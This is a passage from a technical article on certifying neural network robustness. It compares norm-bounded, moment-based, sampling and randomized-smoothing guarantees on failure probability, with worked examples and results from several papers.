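If the analyst assumes a particular Gaussian distribution for the inputs, a computer can calculate lower and upper bounds on the failure probability. Li and colleagues divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. If the inputs are correlated, the method first rotates the axes so that the inputs become independent. The probability of any box is then a product of one-dimensional probabilities.

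1. Start with one large box that contains more than 99.999% of the probability, and mark it as undecided.
2. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and run the network on sample points in it. If some are safe and others unsafe, favour the samples whose outputs lie near the safety boundary.
3. Fit a regression tree to the samples. The tree cuts the box into smaller boxes, placing the cuts where safe and unsafe samples separate.
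4. Use CROWN to check each smaller box. If it proves every point safe or every point unsafe, the box is settled. Otherwise it goes back on the undecided list.

The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safety, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The samples only guide the cuts, so an unrepresentative sample can slow the computation but can't make the bounds wrong.

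The method could finish almost immediately on the two-pixel network. After the rotation, one axis is the difference between the pixels, so two cuts at −6 and 6 separate the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. This gives a safety probability of 99.73%, up to the small probability outside the starting box. The two-neuron network is harder because part of its safety boundary is diagonal. Boxes can only follow a diagonal in steps, so some boxes always remain undecided.

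Li and colleagues tested the method on networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and on controllers for landing a rocket. The table compares it with ProbStar, which Tran and colleagues introduced in *Quantitative Verification for Neural Networks Using ProbStars* (2023). The gap is the upper bound minus the lower bound, in percentage points, and all times are for parallel runs.

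| Networks | Inputs | Hidden layers | Gap, hulls | Gap, ProbStar | Seconds, hulls | Seconds, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (nine networks) | 5 | 6 of 50 neurons | 1.5–7.6 | 4.6–12.0 | 47–386 | 145–747 |
| Rocket lander (four tests) | 9 | 5 of 20 neurons | 7.9–65 | 36–83 | 13–34 | 117–225 |

A third method in the comparison comes from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024). In the basic form that Li and colleagues ran, it halves the longest side of each undecided box. It reached the two-hour limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks, but it did produce bounds on versions with tanh activations, which ProbStar can't handle. After at most half an hour, its gaps were 1.6 to 23 points, compared with 1.4 to 7.8 for the hulls.

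Bounding the probability of safe behavior from both sides can also show that a network is unsafe. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, the upper bound is 97.2%, so the network fails on at least 2.8% of inputs under the assumed Gaussian. A worst-case bound over the moment set can't prove this, because it only gives an upper limit on the failure probability.

The lower bounds are less impressive. Even with the full distribution known, the best one allows a failure rate of 1.5% and the worst allows 8.7%. More computing time would narrow the gaps between the upper and lower bounds, since Li and colleagues stopped refining ACAS Xu boxes once their probability fell below one in 100,000. A gap of 7.6 points is therefore made up of at least 7,600 undecided boxes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow rapidly with the number of inputs. Their networks have at most nine inputs,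 while a network that classifies MNIST images has 784.

The interval also depends on the Gaussian assumption. On the two-pixel network, the glitchy camera's true safety probability lies well outside it.

### Running the network on samples

Sampling avoids the problem of dimension. Run the network on 299 independent noisy inputs and suppose it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most

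0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.95%.

The analyst can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, because each run counts only as a success or a failure. In general, after N runs without a failure, the analyst can claim a failure rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ if (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99.999% confidence |
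|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 110 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,146 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,508 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 11.5 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.999% multiplies the number of runs needed by less than four. Ruling out a smaller failure rate ε has a larger effect, because the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε.

A network that meets the error limit can still fail the test. With Gaussian noise, the two-pixel network is wrong on 0.27% of images, well below the 1% limit, but it has only a 45% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The analyst can't repeat the test until the network passes, because that would invalidate the stated confidence. The analyst can instead decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the required number of runs to 473.

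Anderson and Sojoudi's method covers this test and more general ones. It uses **scenario optimisation**, which replaces a condition on a probability with the same condition on each of N random samples. The analyst chooses a family of sets in the output space, such as balls or half-spaces, described by p adjustable numbers. The computer finds the member that contains all N sampled outputs and whose least safe point is as safe as possible. If this optimisation problem is convex and

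N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p),

then with confidence 1 − δ the chosen set contains a new random output with probability at least 1 − ε.

They warn against choosing the smallest set that contains the outputs. In one example, a network with two ReLUs never produces a negative output, and an output is unsafe only if its second entry is below −0.5, so the network is always safe. The smallest circle around the outputs still extends into the unsafe region, so it can't be used to certify the network. A larger circle chosen with the safety condition in mind can be used to certify it.

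With half-spaces, the certified margin is simply the smallest margin among the samples. The formula with p = 1 requires 800 samples at ε = 1% and 95% confidence, because it has to cover every convex problem of this kind. The direct calculation shows that 299 are enough here too.

Anderson and Sojoudi compared this version with *PROVEN* on image classifiers, using noise spread evenly over an l∞ ball. They computed the margin that each method guarantees for all but 0.1% of noisy images. Sampling needed 25,026 runs per image for 99.999% confidence, which took about two seconds. The table shows average margins over ten images for an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. Worst-case analysis could certify this network only up to a radius of 0.024.

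| Radius | Margin guaranteed by *PROVEN* | Margin guaranteed by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.9 | 36.9 |
| 0.024 | 44.1 | 36.0 |
| 0.05 | −111 | 34.3 |
| 0.1 | −729 | 31.1 |
| 0.5 | −6,872 | 6.9 |

Sampling still certifies the network at 20 times the worst-case radius, while *PROVEN*'s linear bounds become useless at much smaller radii. The pattern is the same for a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, where at a radius of 0.01 *PROVEN* guarantees a margin of −8,717 and sampling guarantees 32.6. For linear classifiers, the two methods mostly give similar results, which supports the view that *PROVEN*'s weakness is its linear bounds.

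The first row of the table gives a lower bound of 68.9, but the sampled margins are near 37. A valid lower bound can't be far above the margins that occur, so the two numbers can't describe the same margins. Anderson and Sojoudi chose the images and rival classes at random, so the two methods may have been tested on different ones. This doesn't affect the conclusion about large radii, where the difference is very large.

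For two smaller MNIST networks, an exact method found that the nearest misclassified input was about 0.07 away on average. Sampling certified both networks at a radius of 0.1, allowing failures on 0.1% of noisy images. A norm-bounded guarantee at that radius would typically be false, so even a better worst-case verifier could not provide one.

### Confidence in a sample and certainty over a family

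The 95% in the 299-run test describes the sampling procedure. If many analysts tested networks that fail at least 1% of the time, on average at most one in 20 would issue a false certificate. The 99.99% in *PROVEN* is instead the share of noisy images that the network handles correctly. A moment certificate has no sampling risk if the stated mean and covariance are correct.

A sampling certificate also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose an analyst simulates Gaussian noise for the two-pixel network and gets 299 clean runs. The certificate for a failure rate below 1% is correct for the simulation, but the network fails on 3.9% of images from the glitchy camera. Sampling from that camera would almost certainly have produced a failure, since the chance of 299 clean runs is about six in a million. The samples must also be independent, so 299 consecutive video frames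 don't count as 299 samples if their noise is correlated over time.

Anderson and Sojoudi extend their method to a finite list of possible distributions by sampling from each and dividing the allowed error δ among them. For the simple pass-or-fail test, covering 1,000 distributions with 95% confidence overall requires 986 runs without a failure from each. The moment set contains infinitely many distributions, so sampling from each distribution separately cannot cover it.

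Covering an infinite family of distributions requires a proof, but the proof can use more information than two moments. For example, the framework of Berrada and colleagues also assumes that every input lies within fixed limits, as pixel brightness does. They used it to verify that networks stay unconfident about unfamiliar images when the exact noise distribution is unknown. They measured the probability that a network ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one, and raised its guaranteed value from 5% to 23%, still below the 50% that guessing would score.

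## Which guarantee is more conservative?

Neither set gives the less conservative guarantee in every case. When the disturbance is random, an analyst can compare the upper bounds they give on the probability of failure. If the noise never leaves a ball and every input in the ball is safe, the norm-bounded set guarantees a failure probability of zero. A mean and a covariance can't guarantee zero for a network that has any unsafe inputs, because some distribution in the moment set reaches them. But if the noise sometimes leaves the ball, or if the ball contains even one unsafe input, the norm bound alone gives no limit on the failure probability. The moment set may still limit it to a few percent, depending on where the unsafe inputs lie. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how rare failures have to be.

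### The radius needed for 95%

One measure of conservatism is how many standard deviations from the mean the analyst must prove the network safe before claiming that it works 95% of the time. The table gives this distance for a linear margin and for an ellipsoid that covers the noise in every direction. The ellipsoid values come from the confidence ellipsoids of Fazlyab and colleagues.

| What the analyst covers | Inputs | Two moments | Gaussian noise |
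|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (linear margin) | any number | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| Every direction (ellipsoid) | 2 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Every direction (ellipsoid) | 64 | 35.8 | 9.1 |
| Every direction (ellipsoid) | 784 | 125 | 29.2 |

At the 95% level, if only the mean and covariance of the noise are known, the radius must be 2.7 times the Gaussian radius for a linear margin and 4.3 times for the ellipsoid with 784 inputs. The ellipsoid's factor approaches √20, or about 4.47, as the number of inputs n grows, because the squared Mahalanobis distance of Gaussian noise is then almost always close to n, while the two-moment ellipsoid has a squared radius of 20n.

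With 784 inputs, covering every direction multiplies the radius by 29 if the analyst knows only the noise's mean and covariance, and by 18 if the noise is Gaussian. An analyst who knows only the mean and covariance but can show that the margin is linear needs a radius of 4.36 standard deviations, while one who knows the noise is Gaussian but covers it with an ellipsoid needs 29.2. For images, using an ellipsoid can therefore add more conservatism than not knowing the distribution.

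### One certified radius and several failure bounds

Suppose a verifier has certified an l2 radius of 1.5 for a 28-by-28 image, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. For comparison, Chiu and colleagues tested an MNIST network at a radius of 1. Suppose also that each of the 784 pixels has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps out of 255. The certified ball extends 1.5/0.02 = 75 standard deviations in every direction, so the ellipsoid method bounds the failure probability by 784/75², or 14%.

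If the standard deviation rises to 0.1, the ball extends only 15 standard deviations. The same formula gives 784/15² ≈ 3.5, which exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous.

If the analyst also knows that every unsafe input lies in one half-space whose boundary touches the ball, the worst-case probability is 1/(1 + 75²) = 0.018% for the weaker noise and 1/(1 + 15²) = 0.44% for the stronger noise. A ten-class linear classifier falls between this case and the previous one. It has one unsafe half-space for each of the nine rival classes, and none is closer than the certified radius, so nine times the single half-space bound is a valid upper bound on the probability of an unsafe input.

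| Where the unsafe inputs lie | Noise of 0.02 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| In one half-space | 0.018% | 0.44% |
| In nine half-spaces | at most 0.16% | at most 4.0% |
| Everywhere outside the ball | 14% | no guarantee |

The certificate, the noise and the moment set are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the shape of the unsafe region. A disturbance leaves the ball when its 784 pixel errors are large enough in total, whatever their direction. With noise of 0.1, the typical disturbance has an l2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, nearly twice the certified radius. If everything outside the ball is unsafe and the noise is Gaussian, the network fails on practically every image, so the vacuous bound is not conservative.

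If only the half-space is unsafe, nearly all of these disturbances are harmless. An image fails only if the noise moves it at least 1.5 in the one harmful direction, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 does this with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. The two-moment bound of 0.44% is extremely conservative for that noise but still usable as a guarantee.

Where the worst-case probability falls between these extremes depends on the number of harmful directions. Suppose the network fails whenever the noise moves the image by r standard deviations either way along any of k perpendicular directions. If k is at most r², the worst-case probability is exactly k/r². With noise of 0.02, this is 0.018% for one direction and 1.8% for a hundred. For all 784 directions it is 14%, the same as if everything outside the ball were unsafe.

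A certified radius doesn't determine how many directions are harmful. An analyst who knows only that the radius is 1.5 must therefore accept the 14%, and can claim 0.018% only with a further proof about where the unsafe inputs lie. The network's structure sometimes provides this proof. If a network has one hidden layer and every ReLU output enters the margin with a positive sign, the margin is a convex function of the input. The inputs where the margin is zero or less then form a convex region, so Bertsimas and Popescu's formula for convex regions gives the exact worst case.

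The two-pixel network has this structure when the true scene is an edge. The margin is then |x₁ − x₂| − 6, and the network fails in the strip where the pixels differ by 6 or less. Suppose the mean input is (60, 50) and the noise is unchanged. The difference between the pixels has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, so the strip is two standard deviations from the mean and the worst-case failure probability is 1/(1 + 2²) = 20%. When the scene is flat, the network fails on both sides of the mean, so its worst-case failure probability at two standard deviations would be 1/2² = 25%.

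### When failures must be very rare

To guarantee at most one failure in a million, the mean of a linear margin must be about 1,000 standard deviations above the failure threshold if only the first two moments of the noise are known, compared with 4.75 if the noise is Gaussian. The gap is wide because the two-moment bound falls with the inverse square of that distance, so each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies the required distance by √10, or about 3.2. With Gaussian noise, going from one in a million to one in ten million adds less than half a standard deviation.

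For an ellipsoid with 784 inputs, reducing the allowed failure probability from 5% to one in a million raises the two-moment radius from 125 to 28,000 standard deviations, while the Gaussian radius rises only from 29.2 to 31.4.

On the 784-pixel image, a distance of 1.5 to a single unsafe half-space guarantees at most one failure in a million if the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of up to 0.32, or 80 brightness steps. If only the first two moments of the noise are known, the limit is 0.0015, or 0.38 of a step. Rounding alone produces a standard deviation of 0.29 of a step, so the sensor noise can add only about a quarter of a step.

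The bound for a linear margin is sharp, so if the margin is too narrow for the required failure rate, the analyst needs more information about the noise, such as a hard limit on its size.

### Noise with a hard limit

Kishida compares the two sets on the same input region in an experiment where a network with three hidden neurons controls a system with two state variables. The task is to find the smallest ellipse that contains the next state, given assumptions about the current state. For the norm-bounded method, the current state can be anywhere in a disc of radius 1. For the moment methods, it has mean zero, and its two coordinates are uncorrelated, each with variance 1/4.

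A state distributed uniformly over the unit disc has these moments. A fraction s² of the disc lies within distance s of the centre, so the squared distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and has mean 1/2. By symmetry, each squared coordinate has mean 1/4.

Each coordinate therefore has a standard deviation of 1/2, and the edge of the disc is two standard deviations from the centre. With two inputs, the ellipsoid bound on the probability of leaving the disc is 2/2² = 1/2. A state spread evenly over the disc is certain to be inside it, but its mean and covariance guarantee only a 50% probability of this. A state that is at the centre half the time and spread evenly around the edge the other half has the same mean and covariance. If the edge points are moved slightly outward and made slightly less likely, the mean and covariance stay the same, but the state is outside the disc nearly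 half the time.

Kishida's formula for the squared radius at confidence level p is 1/(2(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 this equals 1, so the moment methods and the norm-bounded method start from the same disc and obtain the same output ellipse. The next state always lies in that ellipse under the norm bound, but if only two moments are known, the guarantee is a probability of at least 50%. For 90%, the squared radius rises to 5, so the analyst must check a disc with five times the area. If the state is confined to the original disc, it never reaches four fifths of the larger one.

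The actual probability of staying in the unit disc can be anywhere between these figures. For a Gaussian state with the same moments, it is 1 − e⁻², or 86.5%. The shape of the unsafe region matters here too. If all the unsafe states lie in a half-space that touches the disc, the two-moment guarantee rises from 50% to 80%.

The norm bound has an even clearer advantage for rounding errors. Rounding changes each of the 784 pixels by at most half a step, so the l2 norm of the change is at most 14 steps, or 0.055 on the scale from 0 to 1. This is far below the certified radius of 1.5, so rounding never causes a failure. The ellipsoid method uses only the mean and covariance of the rounding errors, which are treated as uncorrelated, and it allows failures in up to 0.045% of images. If the unsafe inputs lie in one half-space, the bound falls to about one in 1.8 million, which is still not zero.

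### The digit classifier

Kishida's other experiment, on handwritten digits, uses six input distributions with the same moments as the images of the digit 6. The classifier labels 98% of test images correctly. The risk level is ε = 0.2, so the guarantee is meant to cover the average margin over the worst 20% of cases. The margin in the table is the score for 6 minus the highest score for any other digit.

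The last column in the table, which is not from the paper, applies Cantelli's inequality to the measured mean and standard deviation of the margin.

| Input distribution | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Correct | Average of worst 20% | Cantelli bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8.105 | 1.135 | 100% | 6.450 | 1.9% |
| Power law | 7.637 | 2.797 | 97.3% | 3.941 | 11.8% |
| Lognormal | 7.424 | 2.379 | 98.6% | 3.869 | 9.3% |
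| Weibull | 7.324 | 2.266 | 98.5% | 3.834 | 8.7% |
| Normal | 7.116 | 1.927 | 100% | 4.280 | 6.8% |
| Student's t | 5.841 | 4.344 | 94.3% | −0.092 | 35.6% |

Although the inputs have the same first two moments, the margin's standard deviation is nearly four times as large under Student's t-distribution as under the uniform distribution. An analyst who knows only the input moments therefore can't calculate the last column. Even with the margin's own moments, Cantelli's inequality allows about six times as many errors as the classifier made under Student's t-distribution.

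Under that distribution, the average over the worst 20% of cases is slightly negative. This does not necessarily contradict a certificate at ε = 0.2, because the classification condition treats each rival class separately, while the table uses whichever rival scores highest on each image.

An example with two rival classes shows the difference. Suppose rival A beats the right class by 1 in 10% of images, rival B does so in a different 10%, and each loses by 1 in all other images. For each rival separately, the margins in the worst 20% of images are half −1 and half +1, so their average is zero and the condition holds. If we instead take the strongest rival in each image, the margin is −1 in 20% of images, so the average over the worst 20% is −1. A value of −0.092 is therefore compatible with a certificate for each rival separately, but not with one for all rivals together. The table also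 gives no sampling error, and the true average could be on either side of zero.

The paper doesn't establish that either certificate exists, because Kishida does not report whether the matrix P met the condition on the input moments. The theorem guarantees nothing about the output unless P meets that condition. The 94.3% accuracy is consistent with a failure limit of 20%, but many networks without a certificate also have accuracies consistent with that limit.

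The classification condition appears to have the wrong sign. Kishida assigns an image to the class with the highest score, but the printed condition requires the worst-case CVaR of f_c − f_i to be at most zero, where c is the right class and i is a rival. Since the CVaR of any quantity is at least its mean, the right class would have to score no higher on average than its rivals. The measured margins, which average between 5.8 and 8.1, violate this for all six distributions. The loss should be f_i − f_c, which is positive when the rival wins.

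Reversing that sign does not repair the matrix meant to express the condition. Its quadratic is a weighted sum of products of two margins, with nonnegative weights. The product is 6 whether the right class leads two rivals by 2 and 3 or trails them by the same amounts, so the quadratic can't be used to distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one. The requirement that it be zero or less also fails when the right class beats every rival, unless the relevant weights are all zero.

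A linear expression for f_i − f_c, with one matrix inequality per rival class, would express the intended requirement and fit the same theorem. These may be errors only in the printed formulas, not the code. Either way, the experiment is better evidence of how the classifier behaves under six distributions than of what the moment set can certify.

In one of Kishida's examples, the classifier mistakes an image of a 6 for an 8, with scores of 3.52 and 5.22. A certificate at a failure limit of ε = 0.2 requires every input within √(0.8/0.2) = 2 standard deviations of the mean to be safe. This image would rule out a certificate if it were that close, but it may well lie outside the critical ellipsoid, because the squared Mahalanobis distance of 64-pixel images averages 64, which puts a typical image about eight standard deviations from the mean.

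### Combining a norm bound with moments

An analyst who knows both a hard limit on the noise and its first two moments can combine them in one guarantee. De Schepper and Heijnen (1995) derived the exact worst case for a single random quantity with a known range, mean and variance, and Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020) quote it in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*.

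Suppose a dark pixel's brightness has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 50% on the probability that the brightness is at least 0.3. The brightness would reach this bound if it were 0.3 in half of the images and −0.1 in the other half, but it can't be negative. Restricting it to between 0 and 1 lowers the bound to 26.7%, which is reached when the brightness is 0 in 73.3% of images, 0.3 in 23.8% and 1 in 2.9%.

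The range tightens the bound only at some thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, the worst-case distribution for Cantelli's inequality already lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is 10% with or without the range. Above 1, the range makes the probability zero, whereas Cantelli's inequality alone still allows 3.8% at a threshold of 1.1.

On the two-pixel network with a flat scene, the limit on pixel changes either removes all risk or makes no difference. If neither pixel can move by 3 or more, the network never fails. If each pixel can move by 3, the worst-case failure probability is 1/9, the same as for unbounded noise. Noise reaches this worst case when it is (3, −3) or (−3, 3) in one image out of nine and moves both pixels up or down together by 1.84 in the others. This noise has the required covariance and stays within the limit.

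The gain from adding a hard limit on the noise can be much larger when the analyst obtains the margin by bound propagation. With moments alone, the failure bound must include the probability that the noise leaves the region where the linear bound holds, and the hard limit removes that term.

Suppose the errors in 784 pixels are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a magnitude of at most 0.1. Bound propagation over the l∞ ball of radius 0.1 gives a linear lower bound on the margin that equals 1 at the centre and has a coefficient of 1/28 for every pixel. Three calculations are then possible.

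- With the norm bound alone, the worst disturbance lowers the linear bound by 784 × 0.1/28 = 2.8. The result is −1.8, so the certificate fails.
- With the moments alone, the region extends five standard deviations in each direction. The bound on leaving it is 784/5², or 31, so there is no guarantee.
- With both, only Cantelli's term remains. The linear bound has a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004, so the failure probability is at most 0.0004/(0.0004 + 1), or 0.04%.

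Assuming that the errors are also independent and symmetric, as *PROVEN* does, would lower the bound to e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

In the same example, the norm bound requires the linear bound to exceed 2.8 at the centre, and then excludes failure altogether. The combined method requires the linear bound to exceed only 4.36 × 0.02 = 0.087 for a failure limit of 5%, but 20 for a limit of one in a million. The two requirements are equal at a limit of about one in 20,000. Below that, the norm bound is easier to satisfy, so the analyst does better to check the whole ball.

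A different measure of scatter can also help. Roos and colleagues replace the variance with the **mean absolute deviation**, the average distance from the mean, which is less sensitive to outliers. They show that if this average is d, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most d/(2t) for large enough t. This is because deviations above and below the mean balance, so those above it contribute exactly d/2 to the average.

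The one-directional edge detector fails when x₁ exceeds x₂ by 6 or more. With the glitchy camera, the mean absolute deviation d is 0.396, which bounds the failure rate at 3.3%. Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance, gives 10%, and the true rate is 2.0%. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, d is 1.60 and its bound is 13.3%, which is worse than Cantelli's 10%. The mean absolute deviation is therefore more informative than the variance when rare, large errors account for most of the variance.

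### Conditions that favour each set

| Condition | Stronger statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The noise has a hard limit, and every input within it is safe | Norm bound | Rounding never causes a failure on the 784-pixel image, but two moments allow 0.045% |
| An attacker chooses the disturbance | Norm bound | The attacker needs only one unsafe input and need not follow the noise distribution |
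| The noise has no limit, and the unsafe inputs lie in one half-space | Moment set, if occasional failures are acceptable | 0.44% for the 784-pixel image with noise of 0.1 |
| The noise has no limit, and unsafe inputs surround the mean | Often neither, if there are many inputs | No guarantee for the same image and noise |
| Failures must be rarer than one in a million | Norm bound, if the noise has a hard limit | Two moments require a linear margin of 1,000 standard deviations |
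| The noise has a hard limit, but the check of the whole ball fails | Both together | 0.04% for the linear bound, where neither set alone gives a guarantee |

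## Do the assumptions behind each guarantee hold in use?

Each certificate assumes either that real disturbances stay within a stated radius or that they have a stated mean and covariance. Computing the certificate doesn't test this assumption, so the analyst needs separate evidence for it. The kind of evidence needed depends first on whether an opponent chooses the disturbance or it arises by chance.

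### An opponent with an average budget

A moment guarantee holds for every distribution in the set, including one that an opponent designs. Suppose an opponent can alter every frame the two-pixel camera takes of a flat scene, but must preserve the mean and covariance of the readings over all the frames. The opponent can make the network fail in at most one frame out of nine. The worst-case distribution reaches this limit, with harmless shifts in the other eight frames that keep the covariance at its required value.

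If the covariance is only an upper limit, the opponent can leave those eight frames alone, but the bound of one in nine still applies. The quadratic used to derive the bound is nonnegative everywhere, so its matrix has no negative eigenvalues and a smaller covariance cannot raise its average. A moment certificate therefore covers noise weaker than specified, as long as the mean is correct.

The same reasoning applies to the 784-pixel image with a certified l2 radius of 1.5. Suppose the opponent's disturbances average zero and have a standard deviation of at most 0.02 in every direction. By the earlier bounds, the opponent can spoil at most 0.018% of images if the unsafe inputs lie in one half-space, and 14% if they fill everything outside the ball. The half-space figure requires the limit to apply to each direction separately. If it applied only to the total, the opponent could put the entire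 mean squared size, 784 × 0.02² = 0.31, into the one harmful direction, and the half-space bound would rise to 0.31/(0.31 + 1.5²), or 12%.

The limit also has to hold for each image separately. Suppose that nine images in ten are 1.5 away from an unsafe half-space and the tenth is only 0.15 away, with the same harmful direction for all. If each image has its own limit of 0.02, the failure bound is 0.018% for the farther images and 1.7% for the closer ones, or 0.19% on average. If the limit applies only to the collection as a whole, the opponent can use nearly the entire budget on the closer images and make 1.7% of all images fail, about nine times as many.

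A radio jammer with limited average power roughly fits this description, as does an intruder who must avoid triggering a monitor that tracks the mean and covariance of logged frames. Even then, the guarantee doesn't limit when failures occur. At 30 frames per second, one ninth of an hour's frames is 12,000, enough for a continuous failure of 6 minutes 40 seconds.

The moment-based guarantee does not protect against an opponent who needs to spoil only one given frame. Changing that frame's pixels from (50, 50) to (53, 47) makes the network fail with certainty, and one such frame among a million hardly affects the mean or the covariance. The norm-bounded guarantee does protect that frame, provided the opponent can't change any pixel by 3 or more.

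### How much larger random noise has to be

A disturbance in a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the harmful direction. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image with n pixel values. A random unit vector has a component of about 1/√n towards the boundary, so a random disturbance must be about r√n long to cross it. The factor √n is 28 for an MNIST image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

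Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier with n input dimensions, random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest worst-case disturbance, r, to change the classification. They extended this result to curved boundaries. They also analysed a mixed case, in which an opponent picks the worst disturbance within a random m-dimensional subspace. The required size is then about r√(n/m), so an opponent restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a disturbance only about ten times the minimum. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √n scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise.

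For curved boundaries, the theorem requires the radius of curvature to be at least 5n/m times the distance to the boundary. With 784 pixels (n = 784) and a single random direction (m = 1), that is 3,920 times the distance, so the boundary must be almost flat. If everything outside a ball centered on the input is unsafe, the radius of curvature equals the distance, and random noise needs to be no larger than a crafted disturbance to reach the unsafe region.

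*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights are usually vulnerable to a crafted disturbance whose l2 size is of the order of the image's size divided by √n. A single step of gradient descent finds it. If the decision boundary were also nearly flat, random noise would have to be about as large as the image itself to have the same effect. The proof assumes a fixed depth and layers whose width doesn't grow too quickly, and it doesn't cover trained networks.

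In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but keeping the content. Across a range of trained network architectures, attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. A popular explanation is that in high dimensions nearly every point lies close to a decision boundary. Proofs of this assume that each class is spread smoothly over the input space, but the researchers found that real image classes occupy regions whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. They leave open whether geometry or network architecture causes the effect of resolution.

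*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same networks against both random noise and attacks. The table gives percentages for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform within an l∞ ball, and a radius of 0.03 is about 8 brightness steps out of 255.

| Training | Accuracy without disturbance | Correct under noise, radius 0.03 | Correct under noise, radius 0.12 | Correct under the strongest attack |
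|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 0.0 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| Against attacks | 83.8 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 46.3 |

The noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, while the attack column counts all test images. This difference doesn't affect the main contrast, because the standard network withstands nearly all the weaker noise and none of the attacks.

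However, random noise at a radius of 0.12 changes more than half of the standard network's correct answers. Anderson and Sojoudi cite tests in which small uniform noise caused error rates well over 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, sometimes caused error rates of 100%. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that even light Gaussian noise can cause mistakes and that models with smaller input images resist it better. The factor √n only compares random noise with crafted disturbances, so it doesn't guarantee that a network resists noise if tiny crafted disturbances can change its answers.

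How weak a moment guarantee must be depends on the number of harmful directions, which Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest disturbance that changes the prediction, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction. It also stayed small in most random directions between those 50, although they counted only boundary points with valid pixel values.

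If unsafe inputs lie r standard deviations away along k perpendicular directions, some distribution in the moment set produces them with probability k/(k + r²). For one direction, this is Cantelli's bound. At 75 standard deviations, the distance in the 784-pixel example, the probability is 0.9% for 50 directions, about 50 times the 0.018% for one half-space. No valid certificate based on two moments could guarantee a failure rate lower than 0.9% in that case. A certificate for a network with boundaries like those Paiton and colleagues measured is therefore unlikely to reach 0.018%.

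### Turning random noise into a norm bound

The *PRBench* results partly support Anderson and Sojoudi's view that random noise and attacks need different methods, since training with noise did nothing against attacks. But training against attacks helped with both, although it lowered accuracy by 11 points.

Randomized smoothing connects the two settings more directly, because it uses random noise to prove a norm-bounded guarantee. Suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, there are two classes, and the network's most common answer over the noisy copies has probability p. As Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, set out, it stays the same for every shift of the input with an l2 size below

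R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian quantity stays below with probability p.

The formula is exact for a flat boundary. If the boundary lies at distance r from the input, a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability p = Φ(r/σ), so r = σΦ⁻¹(p). A flat boundary is the worst case among all classifiers with the same p, so the radius is valid for any network.

On the two-pixel network, suppose the defender adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each pixel of a flat scene. The network classifies 96.6% of the noisy copies correctly, which certifies an l2 radius of 3.65, compared with an ideal radius of 4.24. This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, which could have an unsafe input right next to the nominal one. If the unsafe region around that input is small, it hardly changes the fraction of copies classified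 correctly.

Smoothing avoids the usual objection to assuming Gaussian noise because the defender generates the noise. The guarantee depends on more than the noise's first two moments. If the noise had only three possible values, p would depend on the network's answers at three points, and a small shift of the input would move all three to places where the network might answer differently. Gaussian noise works because the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs largely overlap.

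Hong and colleagues prove that noise with different variances and correlations gives a certified ellipsoid instead of a ball. If the defender adds noise with the camera's covariance, the two-pixel network classifies 99.73% of the noisy copies correctly. This certifies every shift up to a Mahalanobis distance of 2.78, close to the true limit of 3. A full covariance matrix is impractical for an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, so Hong and colleagues use a separate variance for each value and no correlations. They report gains of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii.

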